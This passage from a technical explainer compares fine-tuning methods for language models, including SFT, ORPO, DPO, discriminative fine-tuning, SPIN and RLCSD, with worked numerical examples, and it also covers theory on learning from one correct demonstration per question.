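Ren and Sutherland took the demonstrated answer to one training question and measured its probability as a reply to a different question. Although the answer didn't belong to that question, its probability kept rising until the end of training, more slowly than the right answer's. The probability of preferred responses from the test set, which resemble the training answers in style but were never targets, rose and then fell. So style alone doesn't explain the steady rise. The model was also learning that particular answer to its own question,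 and some of the gain carried over to the other question.

Suppose a dataset contains the question "Why does the full Moon look larger in some months?" with the correct answer "Because it is closer to the Earth". Training on this example makes the phrase "because it is closer" more likely after that question and, to a lesser degree, after similar ones, such as "Why is it warmer in summer?" A popular misconception is that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun, so training would make a false answer more likely even if every demonstration in the dataset were true.

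Ren and Sutherland offer this as a hypothesis about one kind of hallucination, in which a model takes a fact or phrase from one context and uses it in another. Ren gives the example of a model asked to compute the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, with the library scikit-learn. The model imported a function called "fscore", a term people use loosely in forum posts but not a function in the library. In that case the phrase probably came from pretraining. The fine-tuning experiments measured probabilities and did not count false statements in the models' own writing, so they don't show that a rising probability leads to more hallucination. Ren tentatively suggests that more explicit prompts might help by making questions less alike.

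### Adding a penalty to the imitation loss

Hong and colleagues' remedy, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), keeps the imitation loss and adds a term that compares the two responses:

loss = L_SFT + λ · L_OR

L_OR = −log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

L_SFT is the usual loss on the chosen response, averaged over its tokens. P(y) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long response does not score lower simply for being long. The three-token response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a P of 0.71. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. σ is the logistic function from the pairwise loss, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

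Suppose a chosen response has P = 0.5 and a rejected one has P = 0.4. Their odds are 1 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 1.5, σ of its log is 0.6, and L_OR is 0.51. If training lowers the rejected response to 0.2, its odds drop to 0.25, the ratio rises to 4, and L_OR falls to 0.22. L_SFT stays at 0.69 because it depends only on the chosen response, so imitation alone would not reward this change. With λ at 0.1, the total loss falls only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72.

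The gradient of L_OR is weighted by 1 / (1 + odds ratio), which is 0.4 before this change and 0.2 after it. The comparison therefore has the most effect on pairs that the model ranks wrongly and little effect on pairs that it already separates well.

Hong and colleagues repeated their measurement on the same model and dataset with λ set to 1. The rejected responses became less likely, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as under imitation. This is good evidence that the missing comparison had allowed the rejected responses to become more likely. They used much lower values of λ for their larger models, between 0.1 and 0.25, so the effect on rejected responses may have been weaker there.

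On HH-RLHF, a reward model also scored ORPO's responses above those of models trained only by imitation in 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons, depending on model size. Hong and colleagues had trained this reward model on the same dataset, so its scores mostly measure how well a response fits the annotators' preferences, not whether it is true. ORPO's responses beat those of models trained with SFT and then DPO in 42 to 71 per cent of comparisons, with the highest rate at the largest of the three model sizes.

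ORPO produced less varied answers than SFT followed by DPO. Hong and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the five were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. With Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.89 under ORPO and 0.80 under SFT followed by DPO. With Llama-2, the figures were 0.90 and 0.89. The paper gives no figure for imitation alone, so the test cannot show whether adding the penalty made the answers more alike.

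### Fresh samples and downward pushes, tested apart

The summarisation experiment combined two possible benefits, which were training on the model's own samples and learning to avoid some of them. Tajwar and colleagues varied these separately. They compared on-policy methods, which sample new responses from the model during training, with methods that use a fixed dataset. They also compared methods that lower the probability of some responses with methods that only raise probabilities.

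Some tasks had a known right answer, which made progress easy to measure. In one, the best response was the shortest possible, which the starting model rarely wrote. In another, the best response was of average length for the dataset, which the starting model was already likely to produce.

On-policy sampling helped when good responses were rare. In the shortest-response task, drawing fresh samples more often let models reach shorter responses in fewer updates. In the average-length task, it made little difference. A reward model learned from the same preference data scored the new samples, so the gain required no further human judgements. The gain also appeared with methods that never explicitly lower a response's probability and only imitate the model's own samples, giving more weight to those with high rewards, so on-policy sampling helps even without contrast.

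Lowering the probability of dispreferred responses showed the same pattern. With a fixed dataset and no new samples, DPO did far better than imitation of the chosen responses in the shortest-response task and about as well in the average-length task. The cleanest comparison comes from a toy problem with ten-token responses, where the researchers took a method that imitates only the best of several samples and added a single term that lowers the probability of the dispreferred response. This closed the gap to a contrastive method related to DPO. DPO also improved the starting model more than imitation did on the two realistic datasets, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

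Combining the two worked best. In the length tasks where good responses were rare, DPO on freshly sampled pairs learned faster and reached better results than either DPO on fixed pairs or reinforcement learning. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough when the starting model already tends to write good answers. However, these results concern length and reward model scores, and the starting model may be quite likely to write a misleading answer.

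Their explanation also applies to the variety of a model's answers. Imitation minimises KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q the model, and this penalises a model heavily for missing any answer that the target includes. On-policy methods in effect minimise the reverse, KL(q‖p), which penalises a model for writing answers that are unlikely under the target. Suppose the target gives two accurate explanations of the seasons, A and B, equally often and the misconception C once in a thousand answers. A broad model assigns probabilities of 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.2 to C, while a narrow model assigns 0.98 to A, 0.019 to B and 0.001 to C.

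| | Broad model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| KL(p‖q), minimised by imitation | 0.22 | 1.30 |
| KL(q‖p), minimised by on-policy methods | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Imitation favours the broad model, which gives the misconception one time in five. The reverse divergence favours the narrow model, which almost never gives the misconception but has nearly stopped giving B. A model that matched the target exactly would score zero on both measures, so the choice between them matters only because real training falls short of an exact match. Tajwar and colleagues regard concentrating on some of the good answers as an advantage, which it is if the aim is a single good answer, but it is a disadvantage if the aim is to keep the alternatives.

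### Where the removed probability goes

Pushing down an answer that is already unlikely can lower the probability of an acceptable answer even more. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.70, the acceptable answer B 0.20, the nonsense answer D 0.09 and the misconception C only 0.01. A step of size 1 that lowers C reduces its probability to about 0.002, which frees less than one percentage point. But A rises to 0.80, while B falls to 0.14 and D to 0.06.

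This is the squeezing effect again, this time with a rejected answer that was unlikely from the start. Ren and Sutherland prove that penalising an answer always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a simple logistic regression, which confirms that it comes from the softmax and does not require a large network. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning, the same arithmetic gives unusual but valid lines of reasoning almost none of the probability taken from errors.

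DPO raises the probability of one response while lowering that of another. If the two effects are equally strong and act at the same token, the squeezing cancels out. But once the responses diverge, the model computes their tokens in different contexts and the cancellation weakens. Ren and Sutherland found that after long DPO training, both the chosen and the rejected responses had become less likely. Instead, a sequence made by taking the model's most likely token at each position had become more likely, and such a sequence need not be grammatical. Ren connects this with the repetitive text that such models sometimes produce.

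In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. The margin between the chosen and rejected responses can still grow, because the rejected response's probability falls faster, so the model ranks the two better even as both become less likely. Hong and colleagues saw the opposite under imitation, where both responses became more likely but the model got no better at ranking them.

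Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as a reply to a statement. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain that a model represents each word by a list of numbers, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's. For example, if "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1), where the first number stands for agreement, then "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1). The subtraction removes most of what the two negative words have in common and leaves a direction that points towards agreement. Moving in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 2 and that of "No" by 0 (multiplying matching numbers and adding the results).

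The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe request in a set, and used DPO to favour refusals. In more than 70 per cent of the pairs both replies were refusals, so the training mostly contrasted two acceptable answers and often made one refusal less likely in favour of another. The share of requests that the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and for Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

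The two accounts disagree about the cause. Ren attributes the decline mainly to the accumulated effect of pushing down all the other rejected responses in the dataset. Razin and colleagues found the decline even when training on a single prompt, so accumulation isn't necessary, and they attribute it to the similarity of the two responses within the pair. Both may contribute, but there is direct evidence for similarity. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen responses lost more probability when the model's internal representations of the two responses were more alike, and gained probability with the least similar pairs. The number of shared characters did not predict this. Tajwar and colleagues' results are also consistent with the similarity account. DPO lowered the probability of both responses on AlpacaFarm, where one small model had written both. On UltraFeedback,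 where a pair might contain one response from GPT-4 and one from the weaker GPT-3.5, training a larger model raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one.

*ACPO* (2026) reports displacement in models that handle images as well as text, where the chosen response briefly became more likely and then declined. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of the displacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses. A drop in a response's total probability can therefore make the response look more thoroughly suppressed than it is.

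Filtering the training data can prevent much of the harm. When Razin and colleagues ran DPO on only the 5 per cent of pairs whose responses were least alike by their measure, the refusal rate rose. Adding an imitation term to the DPO loss also stopped the refusal rate from falling, but raised it by less. ORPO's loss already includes such a term.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, then run DPO as usual. The first stage makes the rejected responses likely enough for DPO's downward push to act on them directly, with less squeezing elsewhere, and they report that this improves the final model. Their method deliberately causes the rise that Hong and colleagues set out to prevent, because it helps DPO lower the same responses afterwards.

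## Making the missing bad answers from demonstrations alone

ORPO and DPO both need someone to mark one answer as worse than another. A developer who has only demonstrations can avoid this labeling by sampling an answer from the model and treating it as worse than the demonstration. This works to the extent that the demonstration really is better.

*Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (Guo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind called Discriminative Fine-Tuning (DFT). Its motivating example is a pair of answers to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, where the answers differ only in their final digits. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), is also abbreviated DFT, but it weights the imitation loss by the model's own probability for the target and uses no negative examples.

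### Scoring the demonstration against every other answer

Discriminative Fine-Tuning borrows from image classification, where the right label has to score above all the others. Each possible answer y gets a score s(y). The discriminative likelihood of the demonstrated answer compares its score with the scores of all possible answers:

P_d(y | x) = exp(s(y)/τ) / Σ exp(s(y′)/τ)

The sum runs over every text y′ that the model could write in reply to prompt x. A lower temperature τ gives the highest-scoring rivals more weight in the sum. Training minimises −τ log P_d, which has two parts:

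loss = −s(y) + τ log Σ exp(s(y′)/τ)

In the main version of the method, s(y) is the model's log-probability for the whole answer, so the first part is the ordinary SFT loss. The second part is meant to lower the scores of bad answers.

Nobody can add up a term for every possible text, so Guo and colleagues estimate the sum. Before training, they sample a few answers to each prompt from the base model. They divide each answer's term by the base model's probability of producing that answer, then average the results. The division corrects for some answers being sampled more often than others. In their chatbot experiment, they also told the base model that it was an unhelpful assistant, to get more bad answers.

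In the seasons example, the acceptable answer B starts at 0.30 and the misconception C at 0.20. Suppose that under the unhelpful instruction the base model gives C a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.20 each. With τ at 1, one training step could go as follows:

1. The algorithm takes the demonstration A and two stored samples, here B and C.
2. It computes their terms, 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 for B and 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 for C. The average, 1.0, is a fresh estimate of the sum.
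3. It mixes this with a running estimate kept for the prompt, which starts at 1. With a weight of 0.85 on the fresh value, the result is again 1.0.
4. It raises the log-probability of A with a weight of 1 and lowers those of B and C with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights are the two terms divided by the running estimate and by the number of samples.

The table compares the result of a step of size 1 with plain imitation and with a second case in which the samples are C and D.

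| Answer | Before | Imitation only | Samples C and D | Samples B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, demonstrated | 0.40 | 0.605 | 0.683 | 0.732 |
| B, acceptable | 0.30 | 0.184 | 0.191 | 0.095 |
| C, misleading | 0.20 | 0.136 | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| D, nonsense | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.067 |

When both samples are bad, the method works as intended, and the ratio of B to C rises from 1.5 to about 2.3. But when B is in the sample, training pushes it down like any other sampled answer, and B ends up less likely than the misconception. Training pushes B down three times as strongly as C, because the unhelpful instruction made C more common in the sample and the division then gives each C less weight. This weighting partly defeats the purpose of the instruction.

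### Why the exact objective adds nothing at the best setting

When τ is 1, each term in the sum is the probability of an answer, and the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The second part of the loss is then log 1, or zero, for every model, which leaves only the SFT loss. Guo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 for the main version and found 1.0 best in both of their experiments. The method must therefore have done better than SFT there because of how training estimates the sum from a handful of samples. The pushes in the example would cancel out if they were averaged over all possible draws, with the running estimate held at its true value of 1, but they don't cancel out with only a few stored samples per prompt.

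This also helps explain why the running estimate matters. Without it, the average score across seven benchmarks fell from 62.8 to 52.5, which Guo and colleagues attribute to less accurate gradients. Each prompt came up only twice in that experiment, so the estimate had little history, but its starting value of 1 is the exact value of the quantity being estimated. If the terms of both samples have dropped to 0.01, training with only the fresh estimate would still push each sample down with a weight of 0.5. Mixing in the starting value reduces that weight to about 0.03. The running estimate therefore keeps training from strongly pushing down answers that are already unlikely, which is when the squeezing effect is most harmful.

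A simplified version of the method uses the average log-probability per token as the score and drops the division. Its exact objective differs from SFT's, so it tests contrast more directly. Sampled answers that score higher get a stronger push, whether or not they are good.

### Results against imitation and preference training

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, on two datasets. After training on one of them, 395,000 worked mathematics problems, the main version solved 79.2 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 28.3 per cent of the harder MATH set. An existing model fine-tuned by imitation on the same data scored 77.7 and 28.2 per cent.

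The chatbot experiment used 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with the higher-rated response to each as the demonstration. It also applied other contrastive methods to the same sampled answers, including the loss from self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which is DPO with a sampled answer as the rejected response, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that scores responses by their average log-probability per token. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and IFEval tests whether it follows instructions that a program can check.

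| Training | Source of worse answers | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 50.0 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 61.8 |
| SPIN loss | Base model | 49.9 | 46.0 | 23.1 | 57.8 |
| SimPO loss plus SFT loss | Base model | 49.6 | 42.5 | 43.6 | 60.1 |
| Discriminative Fine-Tuning | Base model | 52.2 | 48.2 | 51.2 | 62.8 |
| Simplified version | Base model | 54.1 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 62.6 |
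| SFT, then DPO | Rated pairs | 55.7 | 47.5 | 47.7 | 63.0 |
| SFT, then SimPO | Rated pairs | 59.4 | 44.1 | 43.8 | 62.1 |

The gain over SFT averages about one point, roughly what preference training added. But on TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to the problem of misleading answers, training on rated pairs did better than training on sampled ones. DPO and SimPO with rated pairs also beat Discriminative Fine-Tuning on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares chatbot answers. Their answers were longer, though, and GPT-4 tends to pick longer answers.

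The paper also reports a larger lead over a common pipeline that starts with SFT on a different dataset, UltraChat, and then applies DPO. That pipeline averaged 57.7. Most of the difference comes from the data, since plain SFT on the UltraFeedback winners already scored 61.8. Those winners were selected by ratings, so the experiment used human or model judgement to choose the demonstrations even though it discarded the losing responses.

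Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Training with the SPIN and SimPO losses used the same extra answers and did worse than SFT. Much of SPIN's deficit comes from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks it averaged 63.6, against 63.8 for SFT and 64.8 for Discriminative Fine-Tuning. SPIN is also meant for a model that has already gone through SFT. Still, sampled negatives are not enough by themselves, and how a method uses them matters.

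The gain also doesn't depend on fresh on-policy samples, because all the samples came from the base model before training began. When Guo and colleagues replaced the unhelpful instruction with one asking for truthful answers, the average was 62.4, so about half of the gain over SFT remained. Increasing the number of samples per step from one to two raised the main version's average from 62.3 to 62.8, but using four lowered it to 62.5, which they suspect was due to overfitting. These differences are too small to read much into. The paper reports no measure of output diversity, so we don't know how often acceptable alternatives such as B became less likely.

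### When the model catches up with its demonstrator

SPIN, the older method, generates new negatives from the model as it improves. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) started from a Mistral-7B model that had already gone through SFT. In each round, the model answered 50,000 prompts from its own fine-tuning data, and a DPO-style loss raised the probability of the demonstrations relative to these answers. The updated model then generated the answers for the next round. Over four rounds, its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16.

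One example asks how people in Southampton get to work. The starting model gave precise percentages, including 55 per cent for cars, which the researchers thought were probably invented. The demonstration said it had no current data but that buses were historically the most popular. After one round of training, the model dropped the percentages and named public transport. This may well be an improvement in caution, but the demonstration came from another language model, and nothing in the method checks whether more people take the bus or drive.

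Chen and colleagues ran two controls. Two more passes of ordinary SFT over the full dataset added less than 1 per cent, so repeating the demonstrations doesn't account for the gain. Training for longer on the first round's samples didn't match a second round with new ones. This is evidence for on-policy sampling, but the second round also kept the old samples, so it had twice as many.

They also prove that the process can stop once the model's distribution matches the demonstrators'. At that point the current model minimises the loss, because the pushes on each answer cancel, as they do under SFT with varied data. But real datasets often have one demonstration per prompt, and then nothing on that prompt pushes B back up.

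Suppose A is the only demonstration and the model has become quite good, with probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.01 each for C and D. It samples A itself 60 per cent of the time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPACE* that the SPIN loss is then constant, so the model learns nothing from these samples. B makes up 95 per cent of the remaining samples, up from half at the start of training, when its probability was 0.30. So as the model improves, a larger share of what it learns comes from pairs that wrongly mark a good answer as bad. One step of size 1 on such a pair cuts B's probability from 0.38 to 0.19, but C's only from 0.010 to 0.008.

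A model that has overtaken its demonstrators fares worse still. Under ideal conditions, one round of SPIN multiplies each answer's probability by

(p_data / p_model)^(1/λ)

and rescales the results to add up to 1, where λ limits the size of the change. Take the 100 people who explained the seasons, 30 of whom gave the misconception, and the more truthful model that gave it only 1 per cent of the time. With λ at 2, one round raises the misconception to about 6 per cent and lowers B from 39 to 32 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations puts a ceiling on performance.

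There is evidence that models reach this point in practice. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the trained model's replies better than the demonstrations in about 60 per cent of test conversations. If another round paired such replies with the demonstrations, most pairs would label the worse reply as the better one, by GPT-4's judgement. HH-RLHF's replies are easy to improve on, but a method that assumes the demonstration is always better cannot detect when the model's replies have surpassed it.

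Their own method, generalized self-imitation learning (GSIL), also uses the model's samples as negatives. Its loss trains the model to classify each answer separately as demonstrated or sampled, whereas SPIN's loss depends only on the gap between the two:

loss = −log σ(f(y)) − log(1 − σ(f(y′)))

Here y is the demonstration, y′ is the sample, and f is a scaled log-ratio of the new model's probability to the old one's, plus a constant. SPIN made the demonstrations less likely, the same displacement that Razin and colleagues found with DPO, while GSIL made them more likely. GSIL scored 31.8 on GSM8K, against 28.6 for SPIN, and 36.6 on the programming benchmark HumanEval, against 31.7. Since both methods contrast demonstrations with the model's own answers, the form of the loss seems to account for the difference. After three rounds, GSIL's HumanEval score rose to 42.2, but its GSM8K score fell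 to 30.5.

Wang and colleagues use a similar classification loss and report that it did better with 50,000 demonstrations than SFT with 200,000. In their tests, SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) adds that, because SPIN scores answers relative to the previous model, a demonstration can have a higher reward than the sample and still be less likely.

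Separate classification keeps the demonstration from losing probability, but it still treats a sampled B as negative. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for some prompts the demonstration may be no better than the model's answer, or partly worse. Their method trains the log-ratios towards fixed upper and lower targets. It cannot identify a good answer that has been marked as bad, but the targets limit how far such a pair can move the log-ratios. In their tests on the newer Qwen3-4B, the first round of SPIN scored below plain SFT on all four benchmarks, while the first round of their method beat SFT on all four.

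### Using a checker to find the wrong answers

In mathematics and logic puzzles, a program can check a final answer against the known one. In *RLCSD*, Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) sample several attempts at each problem from the model and sort them into right and wrong. A correct solution by an unusual route counts as right, so training doesn't penalise it merely for differing from a demonstration. This method needs a known answer for each problem, which demonstrations of open-ended advice don't supply.

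RLCSD builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives every token in an attempt the same credit, according to whether the attempt succeeded and how the others did. To find out which tokens mattered, RLCSD shows the model a correct worked solution and measures how likely each token of the attempt then becomes. It repeats this with four wrong solutions, also labelled as correct, and takes the difference:

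signal = log p(token | correct solution) − log [average p(token | wrong solution)]

If a number in the attempt has a probability of 0.6 given the correct solution and an average of 0.2 given the wrong ones, the signal is log 3, or about 1.1. If "Therefore" has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, the signal is zero. Canceling the signal on such words is useful because showing the model any solution changes its style. With only a correct solution, Pan and colleagues found that the effect on style words was about three times as large as on numbers and mathematical symbols. The signal adjusts the size of each token's credit, but the checker's verdict determines its direction, so a token in a correct attempt can lose its credit but cannot be penalized.

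Of the tests run on these methods, theirs most cleanly isolates the effect of contrast. They trained Qwen3-4B with the full method and, separately, with a version that used only a correct solution. Both versions trained the model on its own attempts and used the same checker.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.5 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 77.0 | 63.1 |
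| RLCSD, correct solution only | 74.8 | 61.5 |
| RLCSD, correct and wrong solutions | 78.4 | 68.2 |

Adding the wrong solutions raised the scores by 3.6 and 6.7 points. On-policy sampling cannot explain these gains because both versions used it. The contrast requires extra computation, since the model must process each attempt again beside every wrong solution. Using one wrong solution instead of four gave scores of 76.8 and 64.4, which kept roughly half of the gain with much less extra computation. The benefit also depends on the method. When Pan and colleagues added the same contrast to two other forms of self-distillation, mathematics scores rose by 1.0 and 1.4 points, and logic scores by 0.9 and 0.1.

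## Proved results on learning when only one of many right answers is shown

Wrong solutions might have helped RLCSD because they contain information that demonstrations lack, or because they helped the model use information it already had. A theorem can separate these explanations more easily than an experiment on one model, because a theorem can cover every possible way of learning from the same data.

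Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, analysed a setting meant to capture SFT. Questions come at random from a fixed source, and a question may have millions of correct answers, determined by a rule the learner doesn't know. For each training question, a demonstrator shows one correct answer. The learner then answers new questions from the same source and is scored on the share it gets right. It doesn't have to match the demonstrator's style or range of answers.

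### Assuming a simple demonstrator or a simple rule

A learner can't generalise from a finite number of examples without some assumption about where they came from. Most theoretical work on imitation assumes that the demonstrator belongs to a limited family of candidates, each of which assigns a probability to every answer to every question. Joshi and colleagues instead assume only that the rule of correctness belongs to a limited family, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. For mathematics homework, this means modelling what counts as a correct solution without modelling how particular students write.

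There can be far more possible demonstrators than possible rules. Suppose there is only one possible rule, with ten questions and three correct answers to each. A demonstrator who picks evenly from some nonempty subset of the correct answers has seven subsets to choose from at each question, which makes 7^10, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators. So if the demonstrator is always right, assuming a simple rule is strictly weaker than assuming a simple demonstrator.

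### When copying the demonstrator is enough

If the model family does contain the demonstrator, maximum likelihood works well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved a guarantee for a demonstrator who always responds to the same situation in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n

The shortfall is the demonstrator's average reward minus the model's. N is the number of candidates in the family, n is the number of demonstrations, and R is the largest reward a response can earn. With a million candidates, a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below one percentage point.

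The proof has two steps. First, maximum likelihood brings the model's distribution over whole responses close to the demonstrator's, as measured by the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))². Second, a small distance limits how often the two can behave differently. If the demonstrator always gives answer A and the model gives it 90 per cent of the time, the distance is about 0.103, close to the 0.1 probability that the model gives a different answer.

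Learning can be slower when a demonstrator's answers vary in quality. Halving the learner's shortfall can then take four times as many demonstrations. When every answer the demonstrator might give is equally good, the extra term in the bound on the shortfall disappears, so variety alone doesn't slow learning.

The result also bears on Stiennon and colleagues' complaint that a model trained on human text makes errors that build up as it continues its own text. An older analysis multiplied the bound by the number of steps in a response, so a 1,000-token response would have needed 1,000 times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues removed this factor when training uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does, and the model reuses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. They also proved that under these conditions, no method that lets the learner ask the expert about its own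 attempts can do better for every family. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance did not worsen as tasks grew longer. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

In this setting, the missing contrast does no harm, because a model that closely matches an always-correct demonstrator will rarely give a wrong answer. The guarantee depends on the family containing a member that answers as the demonstrator does, which is a strong assumption when thousands of people wrote the data.

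### When maximum likelihood picks the wrong rule

Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail when only the rule is simple. For example, suppose the learner knows that the correct answers to a prompt are either the ten powers of two from 2 to 1,024 or the eleven primes up to 31. Only 2 is on both lists. The true rule is the primes, and every demonstrator answers 2.

The learner has one candidate model for each rule, and each model gives equal probability to every answer its rule accepts. The powers-of-two model gives 2 a probability of 1/10, and the primes model gives it 1/11. After one demonstration, the likelihood of the powers-of-two model is 1.1 times that of the primes model. After 100 demonstrations, the ratio is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so more data strengthens the preference for the wrong model. Maximum likelihood chooses the powers-of-two model, which answers with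 a random power of two and is correct only when that answer is 2, or 10 per cent of the time. Longer lists can make accuracy arbitrarily low.

The failure depends on models having to spread their probability evenly over their answers. A model that could put all its probability on 2 would give the demonstrations probability one, so maximum likelihood would choose it. It would always be right, though it would never give 3, 5 or 7, which are just as good. Language models can concentrate their probability this way, as in the seasons example, where repeated training on answer A pushed its probability towards one. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that SFT will fail on a prompt that appears many times in training. A single demonstration of 3 would also have ruled out the powers of two.

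Joshi and colleagues also considered a family with this freedom, where the problem arises instead on questions without demonstrations. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the true rule only 0 is correct, while under a rival rule both are. Every demonstration gives the answer 0, which fits both rules. The family contains every model whose answers are all correct under one of the two rules.

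One such model answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all the others. It has the highest possible likelihood because the likelihood depends only on its answers to the training questions. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely questions, this model is right at most 1 per cent of the time.

However, a model that answers 0 everywhere has the same likelihood, just as the two models in the seasons example had the same loss of 0.51. The theorem shows that the bad model can maximize the likelihood, but a real network would probably learn the good one. After a thousand training examples with the answer 0, its shared parameters would make 0 likely on new questions too.

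### A learner that hedges between rules

Joshi and colleagues propose a different learner, which never commits itself to one rule. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer that has the most support, adding up the weights of the rules that accept each answer.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects this answer to zero.
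3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

This solves both examples above. The learner answers 2 to the number question because both rules accept that answer, and answers 0 to every question in the other example, including those it has never seen.

The doubling matters when the rules disagree. Suppose there are four rules, each with weight 1. The learner's answer satisfies rules 1, 2 and 3, and the demonstration satisfies rules 3 and 4. The weights of rules 1 and 2 drop to 0, rule 3 stays at 1 and rule 4 rises to 2. Nobody tells the learner whether its answer was correct, but if it was wrong, rule 4 must be the true rule, and that rule now has more influence on the next answer.

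Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the doubling adds no more weight than the learner has just removed, so the total weight never increases. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake but can't exceed the total, which started at N, the number of rules. The learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million rules, however many answers each rule accepts. Without the doubling, a learner that follows the majority of the surviving rules could make nearly 500,000 mistakes.

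Joshi and colleagues turn this into a method for a fixed dataset by running through the data once, saving the learner's state at each step, and answering each new question with a randomly chosen saved state. With a million rules and δ at 0.05, about 26,500 correct demonstrations bring the error below 1 per cent. If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, the learner still comes close to the demonstrator's accuracy, but may need many more examples.

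Unlike self-play fine-tuning, Joshi and colleagues' method would not penalize the acceptable answer B just because the learner gave it and the demonstrator gave another. This is because a rule that accepts both answers keeps its weight.

The method also extends to pass@k. The learner chooses its first answer as before, then picks each further answer to satisfy rules that the earlier ones did not. For N rules, this lowers the maximum number of mistakes to the logarithm of N in base k + 1. With a million rules and three answers, the maximum is 9. The variety is useful because the answers differ where the learner is unsure what counts as correct.

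This method isn't practical yet. A direct implementation has to keep a weight for every rule, and if the rules are the possible settings of a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, there are up to 2 to the power of 32 billion rules. Joshi and colleagues hope for workable approximations and leave open which family of rules would suit a pretrained model.

They also argue that a question-answering system should aim for good answers rather than try to match the demonstrator's distribution. Matching that distribution can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. For example, if every answer to every question is correct, any model scores 100 per cent without training, but no model can learn from the data which answer the demonstrator would give to a new question. They would handle disagreement among people by having the model write a fuller answer that conveys the uncertainty. Their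 approach is sensible for mathematics, but it gives up the population-level variety that Skobelev and colleagues wanted to preserve.

### One check against any number of demonstrations

Joshi and colleagues' bounds apply to finite families of rules. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, extended the theory to infinite families and compared what a learner can do with different kinds of feedback. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the learner's error is small with high probability. For each training question, the learner may receive:

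- the full set of correct answers;
- a yes-or-no check on one answer that it proposes;
- a demonstration of one correct answer.

A full set implies that every other answer is wrong, and a failed check is a negative example.

In their simplest example, every question has three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3. The learner knows that one of two situations holds.

| | Answer 1 is always correct | Answer 1 is never correct |
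|---|---|---|
| Other correct answers | Either 2 or 3, depending on the question | Both 2 and 3 |
| Result of checking answer 1 | Yes | No |
| A strategy that is always right | Always answer 1 | Always answer 2 |

The learner can check answer 1 once, on any question, to find out which strategy to use, and it then never makes another mistake. But if the learner has only demonstrations, and the demonstrator never shows answer 1, the data are a list of 2s and 3s that could come from either situation.

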